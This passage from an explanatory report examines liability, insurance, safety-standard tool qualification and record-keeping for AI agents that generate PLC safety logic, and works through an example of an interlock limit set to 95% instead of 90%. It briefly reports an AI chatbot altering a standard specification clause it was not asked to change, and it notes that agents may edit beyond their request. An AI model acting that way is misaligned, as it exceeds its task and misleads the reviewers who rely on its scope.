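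The engineering firm's $970,000 would normally come from its professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance, but insurers have started to limit cover for claims involving AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. The exclusion applies to the use of AI and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, so an engineer could lose cover because of a subcontractor's drawing.

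General liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage from a business's operations and products, can have separate exclusions for generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional ones dated January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* shows that the definition of generative AI includes systems that create code, so it would include an agent that writes PLC programs. A machine builder whose policy has this exclusion might have to pay for an injury that its insurer would have covered if an employee had written the same faulty program by hand.

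Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption in most types of cover, but thinks some insurers may charge more for the risk instead. Engineers' own insurers seemed calmer in 2025. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports that most of their underwriters were not yet using AI as a criterion, but were beginning to ask firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work. If the answers start to affect premiums, firms will have a financial reason, which the ACEC Research Institute's advice doesn't give them, to allow enough time for review.

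### What a court would need to know

These lawyers and insurers report no court decision on an AI-generated engineering design. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. The nearest decisions concern lawyers. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) describes an American tax case in which the court found that three of the four cases an attorney had cited appeared to have been invented by AI. It concludes that whoever relied on the AI is responsible for such errors. But a lawyer can check in a minute whether a citation exists, while finding a missing interlock may take an hour and years of experience.

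The division of a loss like the reactor's is therefore untested. To decide it, a court would need to know:

- who chose the agent, and whether anyone had tried it on plants with known designs
- what the vendor had promised, what its own tests had shown, and what it told customers
- which version of the agent drew the diagram, and what the engineer had asked for
- how much time the employer allowed for the review, and whether the engineer asked for more
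- whether a competent reviewer with that time would have found the error
- whether the overflow would have happened anyway, for example because the valve was stuck
- what the contracts and insurance policies say

Who is accountable for the same wrong alarm setting could depend on the circumstances. If the vendor had warned about alarm settings and the engineer had a free afternoon to check them but didn't, most of the blame would be the engineer's, though the firm would probably pay. If the engineer had asked for more time and a manager had refused, the firm itself would be at fault. If the vendor had seen the same error in its tests and told nobody, the injured neighbour would have a much better claim against the vendor, but the engineering firm might still recover only $30,000.

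## What safety standards and records require of a generated design

Licensing boards and courts usually examine a design after something has gone wrong. Safety standards, a third approach to accountability, require evidence before the plant starts. Competent people must still take responsibility for the design, but they must also show that it is right and that they can trust the tools they used.

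Safety standards prescribe how people must specify, write, check and change software because nobody can calculate in advance how many systematic faults a program contains. Engineers can estimate how often relays wear out across thousands of them, but a systematic fault, such as a wrong limit in a program, is there from the first day and causes the same failure every time the conditions arise. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the certification company UL Solutions, lists a lack of confidence in development tools among the sources of these faults.

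IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (the strictest). Other standards adapt it to particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars. The fertiliser reactor's interlock counts as a safety function if the company relies on it to protect people. If a separate safety system does that job, the interlock may be ordinary plant logic, and IEC 61508's requirements apply mainly to that system.

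### Verify the output or qualify the tool

An engineer can either check everything a tool produces or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough to make some of those checks unnecessary. For example, engineers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, so on a safety project they need evidence that the compiler translates programs correctly.

IEC 61508 sorts tools by the harm their mistakes can do. The last column below applies its definitions to a language model:

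| Class | Effect of a mistake | Conventional example | Language model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing the tool produces goes into the program | Text editor, requirements tool | Summarising a control narrative |
| T2 | The tool can miss an error but can't create one | Static analysis, test coverage | Reviewing a diagram, writing tests |
| T3 | The tool can put an error into the program | Optimising compiler | Writing PLC code, choosing alarm settings |

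The company needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the company needs effective measures to control any failures the tool might cause. It must also qualify each new version of the tool and record the tool in the configuration baseline, the fixed list of files and versions that make up a release.

EL-Sayed objects that T1 tools need no qualification or risk analysis, even when their mistakes could affect safety. This gap matters more with language models. If an agent copies the reactor's 90% limit into a requirements list as 95%, and an engineer then builds exactly what the list says, the agent that made the mistake may have been classed only as T1.

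ISO 26262 also considers what happens after the tool has finished. A tool has an impact if it could introduce an error or fail to detect one. The company then judges how likely it is to prevent or catch such an error:

- With high confidence, the tool is at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) and needs no qualification.
- With medium confidence, it is at TCL2.
- With low confidence, it is at TCL3, which has the most demanding requirements.

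A company can qualify a tool by testing it, assessing how its maker developed it, showing that it has a long history of successful use, or showing that its maker followed a safety standard. The same agent could be at TCL1 in one company and TCL3 in another, because the level depends on the company's checks. In the Python experiment, participants fixed only 39% of the planted defects, so a company that relies on someone reading the diagram would find it hard to justify high confidence that it will catch the agent's errors.

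The aviation standard DO-178C states the choice most directly. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output as the standard would otherwise demand. The companion standard DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels (TQL), as the qualification company Validas explains in Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* The level depends on what the tool does and on how bad a software failure would be, from catastrophic at level A to minor at level D:

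| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and the result justifies skipping other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks the software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding level, so for the most critical software it is far easier to qualify a program that checks a design than one that writes it. Plants could use the same idea. A small program that compares 500 alarm settings with an approved list, like a proof checker, does the same thing every time, and engineers can test it thoroughly.

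### An agent that writes PLC code

An agent that writes a safety function for a PLC appears to be a T3 tool, because its mistakes can go straight into the program. A company might object that the agent is more like a programmer than a compiler. Programmers have to be competent, and other people review and test their code, but they don't go through tool qualification.

The objection is reasonable if the company verifies the whole program as it would a person's. The agent then saves time on building the program but not on checking it. ABB's estimates fit this, since they leave the 43 minutes of review per section unchanged. If a manager wants to shorten that review because the agent has become so good, the company needs evidence about the agent, and the comparison with a programmer no longer helps.

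According to Rockwell Automation's safety manual, *Application Development and Testing*, the company's own programming software is certified under the tool clause of IEC 61508 and needs no further justification in the listed project phases. Any other tool needs justification, even when used alongside the certified one, and the user is responsible for selecting it properly. An engineer who pastes an agent's code into the certified editor therefore still has to justify using the agent. EL-Sayed also holds that the companies using tools are responsible for qualifying them, though vendors can help by supplying test evidence.

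### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Qualifying a tool starts with a description of what it is supposed to do. A compiler's makers can say what the correct output is and test for it because the input is a programming language with fixed rules, but a control narrative has no such rules. A vendor could narrow the task, for instance by promising only that the agent copies alarm limits from a table into a diagram, but that would make the agent much less useful.

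An agent's output also varies. A compiler that translates a test program correctly will normally do so again. An agent may build the reactor's interlock correctly nine times and leave out the lower limit on the tenth, or make a mistake because the contractor wrote "must not exceed" instead of "below". Testing an agent therefore gives an estimate of how often it succeeds.

A record of successful use can supply such an estimate, but it takes a lot of use. EL-Sayed gives the calculation for software that runs continuously. If failures occur at random, once every T hours on average, the chance of seeing at least one in t hours is

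P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

For SIL 1, EL-Sayed uses a T of at least a million hours. To claim this with 95% confidence, the software has to run for three million hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, it has to run for 4.6 million.

The same reasoning applies to alarm settings. To show with 95% confidence that an agent gets fewer than one setting in 10,000 wrong, a company would need about 30,000 settings in a row without an error, or 60 plants with 500 settings each. The plants would have to resemble the ones where the company plans to use the agent. In ABB's test, 5 of 173 settings were wrong.

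An update can make all this evidence out of date. The requirement to qualify each new version suits a compiler, which a company can leave unchanged for years. The vendor of an online model may replace it within months, and a new prompt or block library can change the results even if the model stays the same. Companies can reduce this problem by running a fixed open-weight model on their own server, but they then have to keep using it even when a newer model that nobody has qualified might make fewer mistakes.

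### What the next standards will add

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) closed voting on the new software part on 13 November but still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

The new edition includes an annex on tools, which would replace the T classes with a more gradual scheme. EL-Sayed described a draft in 2024. The amount of evidence depends on the tool's effect on safety, from 1 to 4, and on where the company catches its errors. For tools that generate part of a safety function, the draft required these levels of evidence:

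| Effect on safety | Errors caught in the tool's own input or output | Errors caught in something derived from it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the reactor's interlock has an effect of 3. If the engineer compares every limit in the generated diagram with the narrative, level 1 is enough, which mainly requires a plan for using the tool and proper user documentation. If the company relies on tests of the compiled program, it needs level 2. Without either check, it needs level 3, where the draft highly recommends a specification of the tool and evidence that someone has verified the tool against it. Level 4 adds the tool's internal design and tests of its separate modules, which would be very hard to supply for a language model.

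This scheme rewards companies for checking early. But a company could claim the left-hand column because an engineer looks at every diagram, even if it doesn't know how many errors the engineer catches. Planting known errors in diagrams would provide evidence for that claim.

The draft of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), contains little about AI. Its requirements on AI consist of references to outside guidance, and its scope names two sources, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series.

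TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explicitly covers the use of AI to design safety functions. It classifies AI by how people use it and by how well existing safety methods apply to it. On the first scale, level B1 covers AI used only during development where the resulting function can make automatic decisions. A generated interlock seems to fit this level because it shuts the valve without human approval. On the second scale, class I technology can follow existing standards, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into class II or III. Language models are deep learning models, so the same would apply to them.

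That doesn't necessarily rule out agents. The PLC program that the agent writes is conventional software, even if the agent isn't, so engineers can still verify the program under the existing standard. Under the classification, though, a company would probably struggle to qualify the agent itself. TR 5469 only gives information and examples, while TS 22440 is meant to set requirements. Its first part will cover using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. The third part of the series (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*) gives examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. A company that wants to use an agent on a safety function today therefore has to work mostly from rules for conventional tools.

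### Whether European law reaches a design tool

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. AI in a regulated product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety function to cover only AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI meant solely for user assistance or automation. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

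A neural network that decides when to shut the reactor's acid valve could be a safety component. An agent that writes a conventional interlock and is used only in the engineering office is not a component of the plant, so the high-risk rules for products don't seem to apply to it, even though its mistakes can endanger people. It is less clear whether the rules apply to an agent that stays connected and keeps changing the program while the plant runs.

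The July amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws that will contain their own AI requirements. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The new requirements will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine, so they will not cover a design tool.

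These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025, amended July 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 |
| High-risk AI in listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

The January date that APA Engineering gives in its advice to manufacturers applies even to machines with no AI inside. The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to dangerous situations, and the manufacturer must meet this requirement whether a person or an agent wrote the logic. A packaging machine with a generated PLC program is clearly covered, though a fertiliser reactor may fall mostly under other safety laws.

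The literacy duty is the part of the AI Act most likely to affect an engineering firm that uses an agent. The firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account their training and how they use it. Since July, the Act has stated explicitly that the firm doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A firm could therefore comply by running a course, even if its reviewers still miss most errors.

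### What a usable record holds

In 2023, autonomous trucks at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and a truck started moving again and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt, and the state's mines inspectorate investigated.

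In NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), engineer Steve Yates describes the incident and asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation, and whether anyone could reconstruct its decisions from verifiable evidence. Yates argues that such a system must be able to provide proof of what it decided, from what data, with which model and under whose authority. The article doesn't describe what the truck's logs contained.

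The incident concerns AI that makes decisions during operation, while people are nearby. A design agent finishes before the plant starts, and its program follows fixed rules. Yates cites the PLC as a good example because it can close a valve on a chemical reactor without consulting a remote system. After an overflow, an investigator can read the interlock and see that it stopped the acid at 95%. But the program doesn't show where the 95% came from, and the agent's session may have ended years earlier.

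Licensing boards already ask for some records of AI use. For the reactor, a record that could answer an investigator's questions would contain:

| Item | Entry for the reactor | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full request, with the vendor's instructions if available | Whether the engineer asked for the right thing |
| Version | Model, agent software, block library and settings | Whether the company had tested this version |
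| Sources | Narrative revision 3, signal list, piping drawing | Whether the agent had the current 90% limit |
| Changes | The diagram as generated, and each later edit with its author | Who or what introduced the 95% |
| Checks | Expected result, actual result and the person responsible | Whether anyone tested the limit itself |
| Approvals | Name, date, version approved and any open questions | What the signer accepted |

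The record has to include the generated diagram as well as the prompt, because rerunning the agent later may give a different diagram, or may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the model. Even a perfect rerun would only show what the agent can do at that later date.

Changes made by an agent need particular care because it can edit things nobody asked it to touch. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, gives the example of a trainee who has a chatbot adapt a standard specification to a project. The senior engineer checks the project-specific sections and approves them. Later it turns out that the chatbot also altered a standard clause that should never change, which leads to a costly correction and an upset client. The report concludes that reviewers need to know when AI has worked on a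 document. An automatic comparison with the original would have helped more, because it would have shown the altered clause.

Entries also have to be specific. "Interlock test passed" is nearly useless because it leaves out what the engineer tested, such as "raised level by 1% at a time, valve shut at 90%". An agent can produce thousands of lines of log for one diagram, so somebody should link each safety limit to the sentence that requires it and the test that confirmed it. The new edition of IEC 61508 will include a table of requirements for this kind of traceability throughout the software's life.

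### An interlock set to 95%

Suppose the narrative requires the acid flow to stop at a level of 90%, but the generated diagram sets the high alarm on the level transmitter to 95%, and the interlock takes its limit from that alarm. At commissioning, the engineer raises the simulated level straight to 100%, sees the valve shut and records a pass. The wrong limit stays in place, and the tank overflows two years later.

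The level rises by 8 percentage points a minute. The acid valve took 30 seconds to close when it was new, but wear has slowed it to 60. If the tank keeps filling at the same rate until the valve has closed, the highest level is:

| Limit in the interlock | Valve closes in 30 seconds | Valve closes in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 95% | 99% | 103%, so the tank overflows |

Neither fault alone would have caused the overflow. The correct limit left enough room for a slow valve, but no one noticed that the wrong limit had removed that room.

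The alarm might be set at 95% because the agent misread the control narrative, because an engineer gave it an old revision that said 95%, or because an operator raised the setpoint after handover to stop the alarm sounding so often. The program in the PLC would look the same in each case. An investigator can quickly tell which of these happened if the record contains the sources, the diagram as generated and the later changes.

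If the agent made the mistake, the signing engineer would have to show how they checked the limit. Missing this error is harder to excuse than missing an unwritten requirement, because the limit is 90% in the narrative and 95% in the diagram. A list of limits taken from the narrative before the engineer opened the diagram would be good evidence of care, but comparing the diagram with that list should have exposed the error. The commissioning test is also a problem for the engineer, because it showed that the interlock worked but not at what level. If an operator changed the alarm after handover, the approved version would show that the engineer had signed for 90%.

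The employer would have to explain why it considered the agent suitable for an interlock. If the employer relied on checking the output, it would need to show that its procedure covered every safety limit and gave the engineer enough time to follow it. If it relied on the agent's quality, it would need evidence for the version that drew this diagram, since good results with last year's model would count for little.

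An investigator would ask the toolmaker for the error rate for alarm settings in its own tests, any reports of similar mistakes from other customers, and the warnings it had given. The toolmaker could reply that its customer was responsible for qualifying the tool. That reply would be stronger if the instructions told users to check every limit, and weaker if an update had made such mistakes more common and the toolmaker hadn't told anyone. Whether the toolmaker also owes compensation depends on the contract and product liability law.

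The company that runs the plant would have to account for the valve. Maintenance records should show when someone last measured its closing time and what the limit was. The company would also have to show who could change alarm settings, and whether a separate high-level trip with its own sensor protected the tank. Its operators had a partial excuse, because the wrong setting delayed their warning too. With the streams still flowing, they have 75 seconds before the tank is full if the alarm sounds at 90%, but about 38 seconds if it sounds at 95%.

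If the interlock was a safety function, an independent assessor should have examined the evidence before the plant started. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, from a person not involved in the work at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. The assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough and doesn't normally repeat every check, so they would have to show which parts they examined and why they chose them.

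Checking a random tenth of the plant's 500 alarm settings would have given the assessor only a 10% chance of checking this one. But a sample can also show that the earlier review was poor. If 14 settings were still wrong, the assessor would have had about a 78% chance of finding at least one, which should have led to a check of the rest. If the engineers had already corrected all but three, the chance would have been 27%. For an interlock that protects people, the assessor should have traced the limit from the narrative to the test result. The test record showed only that the valve had shut, so the assessor could have asked at what level it shut. Raising the simulated level slowly would have shown this.
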